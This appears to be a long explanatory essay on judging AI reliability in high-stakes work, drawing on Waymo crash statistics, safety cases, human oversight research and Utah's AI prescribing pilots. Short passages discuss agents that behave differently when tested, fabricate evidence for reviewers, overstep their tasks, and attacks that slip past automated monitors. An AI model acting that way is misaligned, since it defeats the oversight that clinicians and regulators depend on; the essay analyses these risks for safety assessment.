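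The starting confidence must be justified, because at 95% she would need no test at all. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give, even a vendor's record of ten successful products out of ten justifies a confidence of only 11/12, or about 92%, that the next will succeed, and only if it resembles the others. Zhao and colleagues expect much of the confidence in a driverless car to come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these more thoroughly than a trained model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that the method could reduce test driving to a feasible distance if confidence is already fairly high.

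A log that counts failures without recording their type can also lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* for a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. The clinic's log should therefore separate wrong approvals from needless referrals.

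### When the sum fails

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that future requests will be like past ones. Suppose the 2,995 clean requests came from 300 patients who each renewed the same drug about ten times. If the agent treats a patient's requests alike, the manager has seen closer to 300 trials, which support a limit of about one in a hundred. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by including the probability that one failure directly follows another. The clinic can reduce the problem by testing the agent on requests that cover as many different patients and drugs as possible.

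Copies of one model share its flaws. If 1,000 clinics used the agent and each handled 300 requests a week, an error rate of one in ten thousand would produce about 30 wrong approvals a week. Those errors would be scattered, but a flaw in how the model reads a new laboratory's reports would cause errors at the same time in every clinic that received them. A test on last year's requests would miss this flaw because they include no reports from that laboratory.

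For the same reason, a second agent is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Two agents that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand would both miss only one in a million if their errors were independent. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helped in experiments, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Two copies of the same model will share even more of their mistakes.

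A change in the work can also make old results irrelevant. If the clinic takes over the patients of a kidney unit, more of its patients will be on doses that depend on kidney function, and the earlier clean run provides little evidence about how the system handles those doses. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody could test software in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Zhao and colleagues later showed how to use some evidence from one environment in another, but the assessor has to justify a belief about how the failure rates in the two environments are related, for instance that the new one is less demanding.

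The average failure rate is nearly meaningless when someone is attacking the system. Even if the agent fails on only one ordinary request in a million, an attacker who finds wording that causes a failure can reuse it to make the agent fail every time. In the Princeton reliability tests, Rabanser and colleagues modelled natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

### What an update does to the evidence

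The most common change is an update to the model itself. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident that a new version had no new faults except to run it for a long time. If the vendor updates the refill agent every month, each version handles about 1,300 requests, too few to support an upper limit on the failure rate below about 0.23%. The manager could support a limit of one in a thousand only if she could count evidence from earlier versions.

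Ferrario and Hatherley describe a related problem for users called update opacity. A doctor learns over time where a system is weak and which of its warnings to take seriously. After an update, the same input may give a different output, and she may be unable to find out why. The vendor may have kept no usable record of the change, or recorded it only in technical documents she has no time to read. Telling her about every change would not help, so they propose thresholds for identifying the changes that matter for how people rely on the system. In the clinic, the vendor should announce a change in how the agent handles methotrexate but could leave out a new refusal message.

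Old evidence can keep some of its value. Salako and Muhammad cite recent methods for applying a clean record to a new version when the assessor has grounds to think the change was an improvement. They also cite proposals to release a system in stages, so that few people bear the risk while the record is short. The manager could also run the new version on 5,000 old requests and have a pharmacist read only those where the decision changed. Reading 40 of them would take an afternoon. This check would reveal many new faults, but only on the kinds of request the clinic has already had.

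### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has gathered more evidence of this kind than almost any other user of AI in dangerous work. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate, based on police records, of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

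On that comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, about 183 where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at three instead of 58. Even if luck kept that number low and the long-run average is nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. The table breaks down the injury crashes by type, regardless of fault.

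| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid running a red light. But Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so the figures don't show how many of these crashes its cars could have prevented.

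The live figures use methods from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The latest paper covers 56.7 million miles, and its main results, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, are 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

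The outside result for less serious crashes varied much more by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS also had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable driver would have reported, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes met that standard. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's rivals.

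### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human baseline includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is reasonable for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace today's mix of drivers, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate one, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, which allows a rough estimate. If taking drunk drivers out of the baseline removed the same share of injury crashes, Waymo would still have about 70% fewer.

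Human drivers' crashes also go unreported more often, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that police never hear of 32% of such crashes. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that they had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The insurer Swiss Re led that study with Waymo's help. None of these objections alone comes close to explaining the whole difference, though several could apply at once.

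The comparison excludes motorways, covers cities with almost no snow, and uses a baseline that doesn't account for the time of day. Waymo stopped carrying passengers on motorways in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The record also combines every version of the software since driverless service began, so it is only indirect evidence about the current version.

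Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Its total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is below the national figure, but there has been at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another vehicle hit him and drove off. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the basic method can only show a rate below about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national figure of 1.09. This doesn't mean the Waymo car drove badly in that crash, only that one death, or none, over this distance is little evidence about the death rate.

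If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, it would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of demonstrating any improvement. The fleet added over 50 million in Phoenix and San Francisco alone in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total within a few years. But the national rate includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive, and a fair comparison with local death rates might take longer. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but deaths might not fall too if the rare crashes that remain are unusually severe.

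### Where testing runs out

Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It divides the possible hazards into groups, sets a standard for each group and tests every new version against those standards. It can't base the decision on the new software's crash record, which only exists after release, but it uses that record later to check whether the process has been working.

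A safety case can support a stronger claim than testing alone because it combines different kinds of evidence. Suppose the manager has shown that the agent wrongly approves fewer than one request in a thousand. The pharmacy then adds a simple program that reads blood test dates directly from the laboratory and blocks methotrexate when a test is overdue. If the manager is 99% sure that the program works, and assumes that it blocks nothing otherwise, the expected rate of these wrong approvals getting through is below one in 100,000. Showing that rate by testing the agent alone would take about 300,000 requests without an error, or 19 years.

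The argument assumes that the block doesn't take the date from the agent, which might have made it up. The block also does nothing about dangers that nobody thought to program into it. Because of the 1% doubt, the manager can't claim much more for the block until she has better evidence that it works, however many more requests the agent handles correctly.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that developers could make in safety cases for advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system could cause one but will not because it is trustworthy. If AI systems become much more capable than people, the developer might also defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

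"It cannot" is the easiest of these to support. The clinic can deny the agent permission to approve methotrexate, and a developer can test whether a model has the knowledge to help build a weapon, provided the model isn't hiding that knowledge. But an argument from lack of knowledge no longer holds once a later model has learned more. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its report on sabotage risk later that year relied partly on limits to what the model could do and partly on evidence that the model had no consistent harmful goals. OpenAI's doubts about GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities likewise meant that inability alone could no longer justify releasing it.

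When developers can no longer argue that a system is unable to cause harm, they have to rely more on controls and on the argument that it could cause harm but won't. Counting clean runs helps least with the latter, because the basic bound on the failure rate assumes that test cases are a fair sample of later ones. An agent that can tell a test from real work breaks that assumption, and 30,000 honest decisions under observation would then put no limit on how often it misbehaves unobserved.

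## Can human supervision make up for what a system lacks?

When testing cannot show that an agent fails rarely enough, the usual answer is to have a person check its work. Princeton University's reliability tracker suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, because people review its output, but not for an agent that acts alone. Human review makes up for lower reliability only if the agent refers the cases it would get wrong and the reviewer notices the errors, and either of these can fail even when the other works.

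### Referring the right cases

Suppose the refill agent decides 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong. The doctors have time to review 100, so the manager has the agent refer the 100 in which it is least confident. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, those 100 will contain about 5 of the errors. The other 45 will be among the 900 requests that nobody reviews, so the error rate there is still 5%. If the referred requests instead contain 40 of the errors, only 10 remain among the 900, or about 1.1%.

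An agent that reported 95% confidence in every decision would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores would be useless for choosing which decisions to refer to the manager. The manager needs an agent with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The table shows how much discrimination is needed, assuming that the confidence scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width.

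| Discrimination score | Errors in the least confident tenth | Wrong among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 5 of 50 | 5% |
| 0.75 (the best agent on Princeton's leaderboard) | About 17 | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | About 40 | 1.1% |

With a score of 0.75, the manager would have to refer nearly half of all requests to catch 40 errors.

In selective prediction, a system decides a case only if its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A vendor who quotes an error rate should also quote the coverage, because a system can lower its error rate by abstaining more often.

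The manager could also run the agent five times on each request and refer the requests on which the runs disagree. Like majority voting, this would help with an agent that errs at random but not with one that makes the same mistake every time.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

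Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and a model trained on their ratings learns to give them, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before it was trained on such ratings, and less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects to score

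*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. The clinic could choose its threshold by the harm at stake. If one wrong approval of methotrexate outweighs the benefit of 999 right ones, the agent should approve only when it is more than 99.9% sure.

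This scoring removes the reward for bluffing, but it doesn't show a model which of its answers are wrong. An agent that misreads a crooked letter without noticing will be as confident as if it had read it correctly.

Some agents stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This doesn't show that the agent asks when it would otherwise go wrong, and Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

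### Errors that reach a person

The 1.1% error rate covers only the requests nobody reviews. If the doctors catch just half of the 40 errors referred to them, the other 20 get through along with the 10 in the unreviewed requests, and 3% of all 1,000 decisions are still wrong.

One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The system was fictitious and erred far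 more often than real ones do, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiment therefore shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it doesn't measure how often they are misled at work.

People can also miss a problem because a system didn't flag it. When ten British breast-screening readers used an AI system that marks suspicious areas, their median detection rate for cancers the system had failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%. A doctor may likewise look less closely at a request after seeing that the agent didn't refer it.

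Warning people may not be enough. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through written cases with suggestions from a language model. Doctors whose suggestions included deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions didn't. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. The problem may not be limited to advice from machines, since in a separate experiment wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert.

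People also become less attentive over a long watch in which little happens. A doctor who read all 900 unreferred decisions would find one error in every 90. If the vendor cut the agent's error rate to a tenth, there would be only one error in the 900, and she would find it even harder to keep looking.

### Teams of people and AI

A reviewer can also make a system's results worse by overruling correct decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone.

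When people were better than the AI at a task, people and the AI together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding people made the result worse when the AI was better, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

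Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. They did not test this, but it is plausible. If it is right, human review will help least where the AI is already better than its supervisors, which will be true of more tasks as models improve.

For the clinic, average accuracy leaves out how serious each mistake is. A doctor who needlessly delays ten blood-pressure renewals and stops one dangerous approval has made more mistakes than she corrected, but the clinic may well be better off with her review. Few studies test an arrangement like the clinic's. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

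Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier, but a later trial that Sánchez reviews fits the pattern. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%.

Results are better in breast screening. A Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women compared AI-supported reading with the standard practice of having two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. Sánchez suggests that supervision works better in screening because checking takes less effort. A radiologist can quickly look again at a marked spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the Swedish trial didn't include the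 AI working alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

### Whether supervisors keep their skill

A supervisor who rarely does the task may become worse at it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

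The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or haste could explain the decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of cases before the period with AI and 30.0% after it. Among the experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a change that chance could easily explain. But the data for that group are also compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, which is close to the Polish result. Neither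 study therefore settles whether doctors lose skill after working with AI.

The clinic can guard against it with little extra work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that supervisors regularly do the task without AI. If each doctor decided ten requests a week before seeing the agent's decisions, she would stay in practice, and the manager would have an up-to-date comparison of the doctors' decisions with the agent's.

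### Approving an agent's actions

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than people in most other professions, because coding agents often ask permission before running a command. In Anthropic's February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show whether people interrupted before or after harmful steps.

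In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described a more direct test. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

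Two more papers show that human review can fail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Under those rules, 148 actions that overstepped the task went ahead, and the users had personally approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak review contributed to 105. Users had switched approval off in 80 of those, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

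For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may click "approve" out of fatigue. A clinic's software shouldn't stop asking a doctor for approval just because she has approved 50 prescription renewals in a row.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found an error in it. Still, the difference suggests that a doctor would give more thought to a proposed change in how the agent handles methotrexate than to her two-hundredth approval of the day.

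### Matching reliance to reliability

John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people work with machines, argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of more trust, so that people rely on automation as much as its abilities justify. To do this, people need the right level of trust overall, and they also need to adjust it as the machine's reliability varies from one function or situation to another.

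Suppose the agent is right on 99.9% of blood-pressure requests, 90% of methotrexate requests, and 98% of requests overall. A doctor who assumes it is 98% reliable at everything has the right average but, like the agent that is always 95% sure, she doesn't account for differences between kinds of request. She will therefore check blood-pressure requests too often and methotrexate requests too rarely.

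In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi point out the apparent paradox that, to trust a doctor who uses AI, patients must trust her not to trust the AI completely. The four remedies below are attempts to make this partial trust work.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. One problem is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Showing evidence is more promising. For example, a doctor can check a decision in seconds against "Last blood test: 4 May", taken straight from the laboratory's record, but not against a fluent paragraph about why the request seems safe.

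The clinic could require a doctor's signature on every approval, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that she would soon sign without reading. It could instead make her record her own decision before she sees the agent's. That should prevent the agent's answer from influencing hers, but she would have to redo the whole job, so it is practical only for a small number of dangerous drugs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approval, and that managers should watch for reading times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

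**Sampling.** If a doctor carefully reads 15 of the week's 300 decisions, chosen at random, and 5% are wrong, she has a 54% chance of seeing at least one error that week and a 95% chance within four weeks. She will quickly notice if a new version of the agent is that bad. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, she would need nearly four years to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Sampling also doesn't protect patients outside the sample. The manager can improve it by drawing more of the sample from decisions about drugs that can do serious harm.

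A second AI can also act as the checker. Anthropic's automatic check of this kind blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them, or 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. These results are for software commands with visible dangers, and a medical checker might do better or worse.

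The main limit is that the checker may share the agent's errors. Suppose the agent gets 50 requests wrong. A checker that catches 89% of errors of every kind will miss five or six. But if 20 of the 50 errors come from misreading one laboratory's units, and the checker is built on the same model and misreads them too, it will miss all 20 and about three of the others, leaving about 23. Improving it from 89% to 99% on the other errors would remove only three more. Epoch AI also found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to let a model check its own answers. A checker from another developer would help, and for overdue tests the pharmacy's simple date check would help more.

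### When supervision works

Supervision works best when the supervisor can see the error, checking takes less effort than doing the task, there is enough time to check, and someone can still undo the action. The clinic can arrange much of this in advance.

| Condition | Supervision likely to work | Supervision likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | The doctor sees the test date from the laboratory | She sees only a date that the agent typed |
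| Checking costs less than doing | She compares one date with the rule | She has to reread ten years of records |
| There is time | She has 30 referred requests and an afternoon | She has 300 approvals between appointments |
| The action can be undone | The pharmacy holds the tablets until the next morning | It sends them within minutes |

Visibility is the hardest condition to secure against an agent that cheats, because the agent may have made up the test date. An outside attacker can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A reviewer who depends on the agent for information can therefore compensate for its lack of skill much better than for its dishonesty.

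Time and reversibility are easier to control. Anthropic used its own model to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The share at a clinic may be higher. If it were similar, a person asked to approve only irreversible actions would see about eight requests for every thousand actions, few enough to read each one. The clinic can reduce the number further by making more actions reversible. If the pharmacy held every methotrexate order overnight, a doctor could check the day's orders together against the laboratory's records and correct any wrong approval she caught before the patient received the drug.

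## How are automated systems admitted to high-consequence roles?

A clinic that holds methotrexate orders overnight can decide for itself how closely to supervise its agent. In most high-consequence roles, where a single error can kill or cause large and irreversible loss, a regulator also helps decide this. Regulators have long made such decisions about people, and the methods they use are a useful standard for judging how they treat machines.

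### How people are admitted

In the United States, a new doctor passes examinations and then treats patients under supervision for at least a year. The state's licensing board asks about criminal convictions and past discipline as a rough check of character. If satisfied, it issues a licence, which it can later suspend or revoke.

Each of these steps makes up for a weakness in another. An examination covers only a little of the job, while supervised practice shows how the doctor copes with real patients. The character check is probably the weakest, because a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed any misconduct. But a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to behave well even if the board misjudged her.

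Patients rarely look into any of this themselves. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a patient who can't assess an AI system may rely on a regulator's approval if that approval is based on suitable trials, just as a patient who can't assess a doctor may rely on the doctor's licence. The reason for trusting matters even when the choice turns out well. A patient who trusts a good doctor only because he is a distant friend of her sister-in-law may trust a bad one next time for an equally poor reason.

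A medical licence covers a wide range of work, but regulators have mostly approved AI systems for one task at a time. This is because passing an examination is weaker evidence of a model's other skills than it is of a person's.

### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system reports either whether the patient has more than mild disease or that the pictures are too poor to judge.

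The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial began. Existing staff at each site took the pictures after four hours of training. For comparison, specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images. The table shows the results for the 819 people whom both the system and the experts could assess.

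| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| System reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| System reported none | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The researchers had set both targets in advance, after discussing them with the FDA. The true sensitivity could still be below its target, since the range of plausible values started at 81.8%.

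The 25 missed cases are less worrying than they seem, because the system detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and eye doctors who examined patients directly in earlier studies found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist, while a missed case may go untreated until the next annual check.

An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the stricter comparison, the less experienced photographers and a more representative group of patients. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss about 3% of cases, but it missed about 13%.

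The trial was a demanding test under working conditions, but it didn't assess anything like character. This matters little for a system that can only choose among three reports and can't send messages or order drugs. The FDA also limited its use to adults 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Some risks remain despite these limits. In the trial, the system didn't flag six people with enlarged optic disc cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it was built to detect a different disease. An eye doctor looking at the same pictures might have noticed the enlarged cups.

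Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so the FDA's scrutiny of the trial was important. The company also accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnoses, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional. This liability gives the company a financial reason to keep the system accurate after approval, much as the risk of losing their licence motivates doctors.

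### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI systems prescribe. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator to temporarily relax a rule for one product. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, much like the clinic's refill agent.

To renew a prescription through Doctronic's system, a patient proves her identity, photographs her old prescription label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent tests. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, restricts the system to 192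 drugs. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Methotrexate isn't on the list, but the original version included hydroxychloroquine, an arthritis drug that requires regular eye tests because it can damage the retina.

The agreement requires supervision similar to a junior doctor's. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it gets there. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

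Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and human clinicians agreed on the treatment plan 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. It tested the treatment of new complaints, which is a different skill from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits a patient.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was in use. The board argued that every refill involves a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it failed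 to meet safety benchmarks. This addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not the later ones, when patients may receive drugs before any doctor reviews the decision.

Delay can harm patients too, for example when someone runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. Doctronic's application reported that all but five of Utah's counties were short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The fair comparison is between the system's mistakes and the harm from the delays and mistakes it prevents. About three months into the pilot, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefit yet. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found ways an attacker might exploit the system.

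### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information before approving, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The reviewers agreed with 69% of the system's refusals and thought the rest were too cautious.

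Out of 100 requests, these rates would mean about two renewals that neither doctor accepted and about nine unnecessary refusals. The real error rate could be higher. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctors might also approve the renewal because they wouldn't know about the symptom either.

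The American College of Physicians (2026) raised a related objection in a June letter to the licensing board. It argued that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show that a system is safe to work alone, and that evaluators should also look for missed problems, medication errors and worse results for disadvantaged groups. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the state reduces supervision. The reviewers so far have been Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

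Doctronic says it can use the results to adjust the system to approve more requests. This would help the nine patients in 100 whom the system refused unnecessarily, but a more permissive system might also approve some of the 19 whom it was right to refuse. The company would need to repeat the first phase, or something like it, to find out. According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in that phase in August.

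Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the chair of the licensing board, speaking for himself, asked who would be liable if a refill harmed a patient. Under the agreement, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic. But the state has promised not to discipline a doctor who is listed as the prescriber on a renewal, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. Careful prescribing therefore depends less than usual on the threat to a doctor's licence, and more on the company's risk of being sued or losing the pilot.

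### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The app chooses a treatment based on photographs of the patient's face and their medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how supervision will decrease.

| Patients | Who checks the prescriptions |
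|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician reviews each one before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The AI sends each one, and a physician reviews it afterwards, once a week |
| After the first 500 | A physician checks at least 10% each month |

However long the pilot has run, the system must meet performance requirements before it can move to the next stage. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the system's prescriptions must match the reviewing physician's decision at least 95% of the time. The system must also miss no "hard stops", which are cases where the patient shouldn't receive the drug and the system should refer her to a physician immediately.

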